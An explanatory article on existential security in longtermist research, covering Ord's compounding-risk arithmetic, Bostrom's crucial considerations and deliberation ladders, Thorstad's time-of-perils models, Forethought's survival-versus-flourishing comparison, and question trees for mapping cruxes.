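# Identifying the factors and cruxes that bear on existential security before choosing interventions

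## What are existential security, risk factors and cruxes?

Existential security is a state in which the total risk of an existential catastrophe, over all future time, is low. The term is used in the study of existential risk, in which philosophers, scientists and policy researchers examine how humanity could permanently lose its future. Some research organisations in this field try to work out what most affects the chance of lasting safety before they back particular projects. They list the conditions that raise or lower the danger and the open questions whose answers would change their plans, then connect the two in anything from a list to a numerical model.

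### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, as would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. An existential risk is the risk of such an event, but writers often use the phrase for the event itself, which causes confusion. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay from the strategy research group Convergence Analysis, cites a model that gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Later reviewers had to argue from plausibility that this meant a chance of causing extinction, rather than a chance of creating a risk of extinction.

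Existential catastrophe is not the same as extinction. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop supporting life, so only premature extinction could count. The term also needs to cover other outcomes that could be about as bad as extinction. A nuclear war might leave a few survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild, a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently shrink the population that the Earth can support without making extinction come any sooner.

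Such a loss may not look like a disaster while it happens. Ord compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers that day, but the child's prospects may be gone. He doesn't specify exactly how much of humanity's potential must be lost, only that very little must remain. He excludes the case where humanity keeps all its options open for millions of years but never uses them well, which he calls a failure to achieve our potential.

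Not everyone accepts that extinction would be so bad. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics give little weight to people who would never exist, that others give far more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness, and that some writers think other species would be better off without us. People who hold these views may still fear a permanent tyranny, but they would rank the dangers differently.

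### The arithmetic of staying safe

Ord describes existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". To reach it, humanity has to preserve its potential by escaping the dangers of the next few decades. It also has to protect that potential by building lasting institutions, norms and habits of foresight that would let later generations handle risks nobody has thought of yet. People can work on both tasks at once.

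The safeguards matter because small risks compound. Suppose the world cut existential risk to 1% per century and held it there. The chance of surviving *n* centuries would then be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 centuries and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000. On average, the catastrophe would arrive after 100 centuries, which Ord observes is only 5% of the time humans have already survived. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on how economists discount the future, considers a higher risk, the 0.1% annual chance of extinction given in the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving one century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

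Now let the risk shrink by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on. Ord multiplies the chances of survival together:

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

So there is about a 90.5% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however many centuries pass. The product stays above zero because the risks (1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + …) add up to exactly 10%, and the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances.

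But a falling risk is not enough by itself. If the risk fell from 1% towards a floor of 0.5%, catastrophe would still be almost certain eventually. The starting point matters too. Ord estimates the risk for the coming century at about one in six. If it fell by a tenth each century from that level, the same multiplication would give only about a 17% chance of lasting safety. Ord therefore advises bringing this century's risk down to a very low level and then continuing to lower it.

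An extremely low constant risk would also be enough, so the risk doesn't strictly have to fall. If the last stars die in a trillion years and the risk holds steady at one in 100 trillion per year until then, the total risk comes to about 1%. This total is what matters, and Ord likens it to a budget that humanity must spread over its whole future.

Ord thinks the risk might keep falling without ever greater effort. Some work, such as improving our understanding of the risks or building an institution to manage them, reduces risk in many centuries at once, and the supply of new dangerous technologies may run out. The point about institutions is more a hope than a finding, since very few have lasted even ten centuries.

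### How much hangs on reaching it

In *#72*, an episode of a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord used humanity's survival so far to put a limit on natural risk. Humans have been around for some 2,000 centuries. If natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had amounted to 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been roughly one in 500 million, so the natural risk must be far lower. This reasoning doesn't extend to engineered pandemics or advanced AI, because humans haven't lived alongside them for 2,000 centuries. Ord's one in six, which is a considered judgement rather than a measurement, comes almost entirely from dangers that humans have made.

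David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the case for action, even though it seems to strengthen it. If the risk stays at one in six every century, then rescuing humanity from this century's dangers gives it about six more centuries on average. That is worth having, but it is far less than the millions of years that advocates have in mind. To expect millions of years, one has to believe that the risk will drop and stay low.

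How firmly one must believe it depends on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Nick Bostrom's (2014) talk on how to give well, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, uses the everyday example of voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but an election affects millions of people. Say the chance of deciding it is one in five million, and the better candidate would benefit ten million people by £20 each. Then the vote has an expected value of £40, perhaps enough to justify the walk to the polling station.

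Ord applied the same reasoning to the future in his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues. If the risk per century is equally likely to be 50%, 2% or one in a million, humanity lasts on average about two centuries, 50 centuries or a million centuries respectively. The overall average is over 333,000 centuries, and practically all of it comes from the third possibility, which would still dominate if its probability were only 1%. Thorstad's point therefore does not defeat the case for reducing risk, but it does show that the case depends mainly on the probability that existential security is attainable at all. Someone who puts that probability at one in a billion should draw a very different conclusion from someone who puts it at one in three.

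### Security, then reflection

Existential security is the first stage of what Ord calls a grand strategy for humanity. Once safe, humanity would enter a "long reflection", taking as long as necessary to work out what the best future would be. Only then would it try to fulfil its potential. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord compared this to dealing with a burning house by putting out the fire, installing alarms and sprinklers, and then deciding what to do with the place. Later generations can work out what the ideal world is, but if this generation fails to achieve security, there will be no later generations, or they will have no choice in the matter.

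Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suspected that the long reflection would look less like philosophy and more like tribal, bad-tempered politics. Ord largely agreed that this was a danger. He said that where argument can't resolve differences in values, the aim would be the best available compromise. He also granted that the sequence treats humanity as a single agent, and that people often need to think instead about what they can change at the margin, a caveat that matters for any organisation with a dozen staff.

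A more recent objection concerns the order of the stages. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, tells altruists to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, which means minimising existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that this should not be the sole priority. They say it would be if the likely futures were all either close to worthless or close to the best possible. But *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of their paper, argues that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in this century without any existential catastrophe, which might leave the future permanently mediocre. If they are right, some of the questions that Ord leaves for the long reflection will be settled before it begins.

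### Factors, interventions and cruxes

Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible), define an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it.

Two friends are thinking of swimming in a lake. Cold water is a risk factor for drowning. A lifeguard on the shore is a security factor. Hiring a lifeguard is an intervention, which is a deliberate action to change a factor or a risk.

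Ord's main example of a large-scale risk factor is war between great powers. Humanity might well survive such a war, but the war would speed up the building of weapons and wreck the cooperation needed to address other dangers. In a conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord guessed that eliminating any chance of great-power war would cut this century's existential risk by about a tenth. By his estimates, that is more than a percentage point, and far more than asteroids contribute. Because factors overlap, their shares of the total risk need not add up to 100%. Better education might be a security factor. Ord worried that, because almost any good cause lowers existential risk a little, people could use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. A large factor can still be a poor target if thousands of others are working on it or if no one knows how to change it.

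A crux is a question whose answer would change what someone does or would explain why two parties disagree. In an example from LessWrong's *Double Crux*, a guide to resolving disagreements, the friends at the lake disagree about going in because one believes there are crocodiles in the water and the other believes there are none. "Are there crocodiles?" is a crux because either friend would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles. Contributors to the EA Forum define a crux as the belief rather than the question, which is nearly equivalent. They give the example of someone who works on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within a few decades, and who would switch to another problem if they stopped expecting it.

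A factor is a condition in the world, while a crux is a question that someone is unsure about, or that people disagree on, and whose answer affects a decision. Suppose two friends are deciding whether to swim in a river. Any crocodiles in the water are a factor even if the friends don't know about them. Whether there are crocodiles is a crux only if the friends are unsure or disagree, and the answer would affect their decision. The cold water is also a factor, but it isn't a crux because both friends know about it and would swim anyway. Some cruxes aren't about factors at all. For example, whether people who would never be born matter morally can't be settled by studying the world's dangers, but a good deal of spending depends on the answer.

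Bostrom defines a crucial consideration as an argument, idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, instead of merely adjusting it. He imagines a hiker with a map and compass who is working out how much drinking water to pour away to lighten the load, and who then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle's direction had nothing to do with north, so all the careful reckoning was worthless. Crucial considerations can also arrive one after another, each reversing the conclusion drawn from the one before.

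### Committing money before the sign is known

Foundations have to spend this year's budgets and graduates have to choose careers while it is still uncertain whether some actions lower existential risk or raise it. Funding nanotechnology, one of Bostrom's examples, might bring better medicine and clean energy, but it might also bring new weapons of mass destruction. A donor who misjudges the size of a benefit gets poor value, which is less serious than funding work that turns out to do harm. EA Forum's *Crucial consideration* quotes Bostrom's worry that our most careful efforts "might well be pushing things further away from where they ought to be".

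In most fields people can learn by trial and error, but Ord points out that existential risks allow no second chances, so they call for foresight. This is the best reason to identify the factors and cruxes before choosing interventions. Study takes time, though, and the risk continues in the meantime. If Ord's one in six estimate is spread evenly over the century, each decade carries a little under a 2% chance of catastrophe. By acting sooner, a single organisation could remove at most a tiny fraction of that risk, but reductions of that size are what such organisations hope to achieve.

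Several kinds of organisation do this mapping. University institutes have done some of it, including the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which published the papers by Greaves and Thorstad, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Independent research groups such as Convergence Analysis and Forethought work on strategy directly. Grantmakers need a view of what matters before they divide a budget, and advisory bodies such as 80,000 Hours need one before they recommend careers.

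## How can one overlooked consideration reverse a plan?

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom told the story of the hiker's broken compass and then defined crucial considerations more exactly. An altruist has a fixed standard for judging outcomes, such as total welfare, and adopts a high-level subgoal that seems to serve it, such as speeding up a branch of science. A crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing that subgoal. The altruist still holds the same standard but has lost the reason for pursuing the subgoal.

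Researchers may find only part of such a consideration. Bostrom called an argument, idea or piece of data a "crucial consideration component" if it wouldn't change a plan by itself but has a fair chance of being central to something that would. A component seems intriguing but has no clear use until someone combines it with another piece. This kind of research is therefore hard to judge by the decisions it changes in the year it appears.

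Bostrom calls a series of crucial considerations that keep reversing the verdict on the same subgoal a "deliberation ladder". In his voting example, the expected-value case for voting is only one rung. The voter then reflects that a vote can matter only in a close election, where about half the voters choose the worse candidate. So either the candidates are about equally good or voters are very bad at telling which is better, and both suggest staying at home. Next the voter thinks that they judge candidates better than most people do, and then that nearly everyone believes this about themselves. Bostrom reached ten rungs before he gave up.

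### The nanotechnology ladder

Bostrom's other ladder concerns whether to support more funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Parts of the ladder come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. In his slides for the talk, Bostrom wrote "X-Tech" instead of "nanotechnology" because much of the argument would apply to any technology with large benefits and large dangers.

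1. Fund it, because it could lead to better medicine, better manufacturing and clean energy. The only premise so far is that the technology has large benefits.
2. Don't fund it, because armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction. This adds the premise that the technology could threaten humanity's survival, which would outweigh the benefits.
3. Fund it after all. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it. The new premise is that refusing to fund the work affects who does it but not whether it happens.
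4. Don't add funding. The responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only bring the dangers closer and leave less time to prepare. This assumes that their lead is safe without the extra money.
5. Fund it as heavily as possible, starting now. Almost nobody is preparing for the dangers, and nobody will until a massive project is under way. A project that starts earlier starts from a lower level of technology, so it takes longer and leaves more time for preparation. The added premise is that serious preparation begins with the project and not before it.
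6. Oppose extra funding. If superintelligent machines or ubiquitous surveillance came first, they might remove or reduce the danger from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not reduce the dangers that they bring, which humanity will have to face anyway. The new premise is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the time spent preparing for one of them.
7. Don't oppose it. Opposition would annoy the people who work on nanotechnology, and other scientists might come to see the critics as anti-science. A small group has little influence over national budgets, but it might persuade friendly researchers to add safeguards. This premise is about the group itself and where its influence lies.

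A funder that stopped at any of these points would have had a respectable argument for its decision. The premise that somebody will develop the technology anyway is a good example of a component, because it doesn't favour either side by itself. It supports funding when combined with the worry about irresponsible developers, and opposition when combined with the point about the order of arrival.

The last step also shifts the argument from what would be best for the world to what a few people can achieve without wasting the goodwill they have. An organisation could therefore believe that slower progress would be safer and still do nothing to slow it down. Bostrom meant the ladder as an illustration and did not defend each step. He also saw no clear reason to think that the seventh step was the last.

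### Why reversals cluster around distant aims

One overlooked consideration rarely reverses the plans of someone who wants a healthy family, a good career and some time to relax. Bostrom suggested several possible reasons why this happens so often to utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare across all of time and space.

People trying to live ordinary good lives can learn what works from the billions who have tried before them, and evolution may have shaped human preferences to fit opportunities that humans can take. Most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in a distant future that no one has experienced. Ordinary preferences also level off as quantities grow. Few parents would say that raising a thousand children is a thousand times better than raising one. Remote, enormous possibilities therefore outweigh everything else in a utilitarian's plans but not in most people's.

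The goal can be hard to make sense of. If the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinite amounts of good and bad, and it isn't obvious how any action could make the total better or worse. Bostrom also thought that humanity might be fairly close to a pivotal point in history, such as the arrival of superintelligence, near enough to make out its outline but too far away to know what to do about it. Finally, researchers may have acquired some of the key concepts for thinking about these matters only recently, and so may still be making major discoveries quickly.

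If recent concepts were the main cause of the reversals, a patient organisation could wait for them to slow down. Waiting is less likely to solve the lack of feedback, because nobody will ever see how the next billion years would have gone under a different grant. Bostrom did not say how much weight each explanation deserves. He also did not count reversals in different fields, so the claim that they cluster around very long-term aims rests on his examples and on how plausible these explanations are.

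### Signposts

A chess player faces a milder form of the same problem. The player cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so they look perhaps a dozen moves ahead and judge the resulting position by a rough formula that gives points for material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Bostrom wanted something similar for altruists. He began with Maxipok, his rule of minimising existential risk, but that is still a very high-level aim, so he looked for more tangible quantities that could stand in for it. He suggested wisdom, international cooperation, faster progress on protective technologies and slower progress on dangerous ones.

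He called such quantities signposts. A good signpost is visible from afar, meaning people can easily tell whether an action would raise or lower it. They should also have strong reasons to be sure whether they want more or less of it.

It is hard to find a signpost that is both certain to indicate improvement and easy to recognise. An altruist can be certain of wanting more expected value, but that doesn't help them choose between two grants, because nobody can see directly which one produces more. The number of people in a room is easy to count and change, but it is unclear whether having more people in the room makes the world better. A useful signpost has to be a compromise, usually one that is easier to recognise but less certain to indicate improvement.

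In his own list, which he called very tentative, Bostrom wanted faster progress on controlling advanced AI and on the biological enhancement of human intelligence, more international peace and cooperation, and a larger effective altruism movement. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware, AI and nanotechnology. He also wanted slower progress in synthetic biology and whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), but was less confident about these. He wanted the first project to develop successful AI to be years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it would have time to slow down at the end and add safety measures.

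Bostrom reasoned that faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. They might also allow people to build it by brute force, with little understanding of what they were doing. But he did not consider this a decisive argument against faster hardware, because someone who expected nanotechnology to wipe out humanity shortly might prefer to take their chances with AI as soon as possible.

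He could not decide whether economic growth is good or bad overall, or even whether preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes is. A limited disaster might prompt the world to build safeguards that later protect it from a much larger one. He also imagined a secretary in a university computer science department who sets up a mailing list to send announcements faster. The department runs a little better, AI perhaps arrives a little sooner, and the world may be worse off in expectation. An effect that small would hardly worry anyone in practice, but the example shows that common sense about what is helpful may be wrong on a different timescale.

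The list leaves out leverage, or how much anyone can do about each item, so it can help people orient themselves but not decide which projects to fund. The chess comparison also makes the list seem a little more rigorous than it is. The weights in a chess formula come from masters who have played thousands of games, or from computers that have learned from them. Nobody has a record of civilisations that did or did not reach existential security from which to estimate how much wisdom matters compared with cooperation.

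### A model of undiscovered reversals

Bostrom offered only partial remedies, such as avoiding hasty and irrevocable steps, and he did not estimate how much confidence a verdict deserves when further rungs may be waiting. A simple model, which is the author's illustration and not Bostrom's, gives some idea. Suppose that *n* considerations remain undiscovered and that each has an independent probability *q* of reversing the sign of the verdict. Two reversals cancel out, so the present verdict survives if the number of reversals is even. The probability of that is

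½(1 + (1 − 2*q*)ⁿ)

If a verdict starts out certain and each new consideration has a 20% chance of reversing it, the probability that the verdict is right falls to 80% after one consideration, 68% after two, about 61% after three, and 50.3% after ten. Each consideration multiplies the probability's margin above 50% by (1 − 2*q*), where *q* is the chance of reversal. When *q* is 0.2, the margin shrinks to three-fifths of its previous size each time.

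If a project gains 100 units when the verdict is right and loses 100 when it is wrong, three such considerations cut its expected value from 100 to about 22. The project is still worth doing, but a reliable alternative worth 30 would be better. In this model, as long as *q* is below one half, doing what currently seems best always has a higher expected value than doing the opposite.

The result depends heavily on *q*. At 0.05, the verdict has about an 86% chance of standing after three considerations and a 67% chance after ten. There is no good way to measure *q*. It can't be estimated from the nanotechnology ladder, because Bostrom chose those considerations for changing the verdict and would have left out any that merely confirmed it. An organisation that recorded every major argument it examined, including those that changed nothing, would have a better estimate than famous examples could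 provide.

The 61% figure applies when the three considerations are independent. If they all depend on the same fact, so that either all of them reverse the verdict or none does, the verdict survives with probability 80%, and an organisation could settle the matter by investigating that one fact. In the model, every reversal also turns a benefit of 100 into a harm of exactly 100. In practice, a new argument may only shrink the benefit, or it may reveal a harm far larger than the benefit, in which case even a 61% chance of being right would not justify going ahead.

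### What a safer century is worth

A consideration can be crucial even if it doesn't change whether an intervention is good or bad. If it makes a benefit two hundred times larger or smaller, a foundation may have to reconsider its whole budget. Thorstad's papers on "existential risk pessimism", the view that existential risk this century is very high, contain an example that requires only a little algebra.

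His starting point is a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, through the second with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected value of the future:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

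At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it comes to 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of getting through the century rises by *f·r*. Getting through is worth *v*/*r*, which covers both this century and the hope of later ones. The gain is therefore

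*f·r* × *v*/*r* = *f·v*

The risk has cancelled out. A higher risk means that there is more danger to remove, but it also means that there is less future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value. (At a constant risk of one in six, a rescue buys about six centuries, but humanity needs rescuing in only one case in six.)

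Pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it even more if reductions are measured in percentage points. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005*v* when it is 20%. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, adds that lowering the risk by one part in a trillion would gain a trillionth of a century's value, and that lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

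Everything changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad takes the phrase "time of perils" from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that technological civilisations might pass through a dangerous period and either learn to control their powers or perish. Suppose the perilous period lasts just this century and the risk then falls to a much lower level, *s*, and stays there. Getting through this century is now worth *v*/*s*, so cutting its risk by a fraction *f* gains

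*f·r* × *v*/*s* = *f·r·v*/*s*

If this century's risk, *r*, is 20% and the risk in each later century, *s*, is 0.1%, a 10% cut in *r* gains 20 centuries' worth of value. If the risk never falls from 20%, the same cut gains a tenth of a century. This 200-fold difference comes entirely from the assumption about risk after 2100. When risk is expected to fall to *s*, a higher estimate of this century's risk strengthens the case for action, because the gain is proportional to *r*.

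The danger also has to pass soon. If the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, Thorstad's formula for the gain becomes

*f·v*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f·r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first part cannot exceed *v*. The second contains the value of a safe future, multiplied by the chance of surviving all the other dangerous centuries. The table below gives the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the perilous period is 20%.

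| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

(In the text of his penultimate draft, Thorstad gives 160 centuries for a two-century peril with a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula yields 16.)

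Thorstad compares two patients. The first has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but will probably live a long life if they survive it, so it makes sense for them to spend a great deal on getting through it. The second faces the same daily risk for a whole year. They will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

### Could the danger pass?

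Thorstad considers several ways to defend the case for reducing risk without assuming that the danger passes. One is that later centuries might be more valuable than this one, because they could hold more people with better lives. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5*v*, and if it grows with the square of that number, 4.5*v*. Both are improvements but far from astronomical. At a risk of 0.2%, the same two assumptions give 50*v* and 49,950*v*, so growth strengthens the case much more for optimists about risk than for pessimists.

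A present action might instead lower the risk in every future century. If that risk is a constant 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries. Even if a lasting institution of the kind Ord hopes will keep humanity safe removed nine-tenths of the risk forever, 2% per century would remain, and humanity would last about 50 centuries on average. To get close to existential security, the institution would have to cut the risk much further or keep reducing it over time.

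So the pessimist needs a reason to expect risk to fall steeply and soon. Sagan and Ord both appeal to growing wisdom, and Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce risk so much so quickly. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people already has a twentieth of humanity's stake in survival, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as much reason to act as that country does.

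He finds an economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner more impressive. As societies get richer, people value extra consumption less and staying alive more. Societies should then shift workers and research towards safety, and under certain conditions the risk falls towards zero. But Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to how much people consume, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technologies such as engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country has a reason to let others pay.

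Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at about one in ten thousand this century. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad leaves unanswered the defence that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single entity that could manage every other risk. He sets this aside as too large a subject for the paper, which is reasonable but leaves a considerable gap, since many pessimists may have this route in mind. Such an entity could also impose the kind of permanent tyranny that counts as an existential catastrophe.

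Another reply, based on Ord's averaging argument, is that nobody needs to be confident that the danger will pass. By Thorstad's formulas, with *r* at 20% and *s* at 0.1%, a one-century peril contributes more to the expected gain than constant risk does once its probability exceeds roughly 0.5%. Thorstad's reasons for doubting the time of perils don't obviously push its probability that low. And Ord's one in six is an estimate for the coming century only, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to the same risk in every later century.

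Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than everything else. He allows that some ways of reducing it may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and he sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects to calculations that focus on cumulative risk over a very long time instead of the risk in a given period. Existential security concerns cumulative risk, so an organisation that aims for it can easily make this mistake. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point lowers the all-time risk by less than that, and hardly at all if the risk stays at 20% per century.

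### Survival or better futures

All of these formulas take *v*, the value of a century, as given. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that improving the futures in which humanity survives is a priority for altruists roughly comparable to making survival more likely.

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a Forethought supplement, approximates the value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S*, or Surviving, is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. *F*, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. A catastrophe here means a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value, so a permanently mediocre future worth 5% of the best would count as survival.

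MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, which makes the expected value of the future 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

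The multiple of 36 depends entirely on these inputs, and Forethought considers values that put it anywhere from 1.9 to 9,801. Flourishing has more room for improvement whenever *S* is larger than *F*. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill pointed out that if *F* is 10%, this holds as long as existential risk this century is below 90%, although his argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) acknowledge in *No Easy Eutopia* that the case for Flourishing would also weaken if humanity were very likely to reach a near-best future once it had survived, because there would then be more to gain from ensuring survival.

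Forethought also argues that the worlds saved from catastrophe may tend to be those with less valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run one, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. If an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that this is the badly run world, so the expected value of the future it saves is only 1.9%, about a fifth of the average *F* of 10%. Forethought acknowledges that the correlation could run the other way. If very capable AI needs little computing power, for example, that might make a takeover more likely and also make the future more valuable if humanity avoids one.

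A problem's size alone doesn't make it a priority, and MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody may know how to improve the long-term future. Most people don't want to die, so funders of risk reduction can expect some help from the public once a danger becomes clear. Forethought estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. But few people care how a future society will divide the resources of other solar systems, which makes the subject neglected and also makes progress harder. Much of the work would need international regulation, and some of it may not produce results before AI transforms the world.

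Forethought guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. It also guesses that the problem is about 100 times larger in scale. Taken literally, these numbers would make Flourishing about 100 times more important to work on, but Forethought claims only that it is at least in the same ballpark. Since Forethought's conclusion is so much weaker than its numbers imply, readers probably shouldn't put much weight on the numbers either.

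The main evidence for tractability is historical. A decade earlier, work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens also looked hopeless, but years of research and new organisations gave people useful things to do. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anyone was safer as a result. This is a fair challenge, because having more organisations to fund doesn't show that risk has fallen.

The division between survival and flourishing has critics too. In March 2025, the EA Forum held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* on whether, at the margin, reducing the chance of extinction is better than increasing the value of futures in which we survive. One participant in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* thought the question gave little practical guidance because a lot of work affects both. They also classed most existential risk from AI as affecting the future's value,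 since AI successors could survive even if every human died. Forethought, however, counts preventing a worthless AI takeover as work on survival. People who classify AI risk differently could therefore agree about which project to fund and still vote on opposite sides.

Forethought's model also treats the chance of surviving later centuries as fixed, which is a more damaging omission. If that chance is very low, as Thorstad fears, work on survival and work on flourishing lose value in the same proportion, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But the assumption leaves out work to make later centuries safer, which is half of what Ord means by reaching existential security. If such work is possible, it may be worth more than either option in the model.

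A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* suggested that if near-best futures are a tiny target that humanity will probably miss, it might be wiser to look instead for changes that reliably improve society and are hard to undo. Another asked why anyone should expect the future to be good at all, when the people in it may be so different from us. Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author, replied that the series had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because he thought them very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

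Forethought's supplement assumes that *F* is positive. If *F* were −10% instead of 10%, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would make the expected future worse by as much as it now seems to improve it.

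## How are factors and questions put on a map?

Thorstad's and Forethought's formulas contain only a few quantities, such as the risk per century and the value of a safe future. An organisation that hopes to change one of these quantities has to work out what affects it, and soon has a list of dozens of relevant conditions and open questions. Researchers have organised such lists in four main ways.

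| Kind of map | What it contains | How people build it | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tree | Open questions, each split into narrower ones | By reading widely and collecting disagreements | Weights, and any rule for combining the answers |
| Factor analysis | Conditions, and the effect of each on total risk | By estimating the risk at different levels of a factor | How the harm would come about |
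| Staged decomposition | The steps from a first accident to a catastrophe | By estimating the chance of each step given the earlier ones | Slow losses that have no clear stages |
| Linked model | Hypotheses joined by arrows, sometimes with probabilities | With literature reviews, expert estimates and modelling software | Hypotheses that nobody thought to include |

### Question trees

Michael Aird compiled *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020) for Convergence Analysis. Longtermists give high priority to improving the long-term future, and Aird wanted to collect the questions that lead them to different conclusions about how to do it. He sorted the questions by topic and arranged them in a tree, with broad questions split into narrower ones that help answer them. Linked documents list other people's writing on each topic. Aird also kept a public copy open for suggestions.

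A question could qualify for the map if longtermists might disagree about it, with their different beliefs playing an explicit role in their strategies. It could also qualify if some longtermists might think that learning more about it would change their choices, or if some might not have noticed it but noticing it could influence what they do. Aird left out most moral questions and any question on which practically all longtermists agree. He took longtermism as a starting assumption and left the details of particular fields to more specialised maps.

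One branch concerns global catastrophes and the collapse of civilisation. One question near the top is how much worse a global catastrophe would make humanity's long-term prospects. The answer depends on how likely a catastrophe of a given severity is to cause a collapse, which depends partly on how resilient society is. It also depends on what would follow. Aird lists five outcomes: extinction, permanent stagnation, repeated collapse, full recovery, and a "scarred" recovery, in which technology and the economy return but humanity's prospects remain worse. Further down are questions a specialist could study, such as how many survivors would have enough genetic diversity to keep the species going, and how many people an economy needs before they can specialise.

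The vague worry about collapse is now a question a geneticist could work on, but it may not be the best question to work on. A reader with a background in population biology commented that genetics was probably not the most important factor in whether humanity would recover. They imagined 10,000 survivors spread across the globe in about 100 groups of 100. Such a population would be especially likely to die out while its numbers stayed small, and a lack of genetic diversity is only one possible reason. A precise answer to the genetic question would therefore tell us less about whether humanity would recover than the question's place in the tree suggests.

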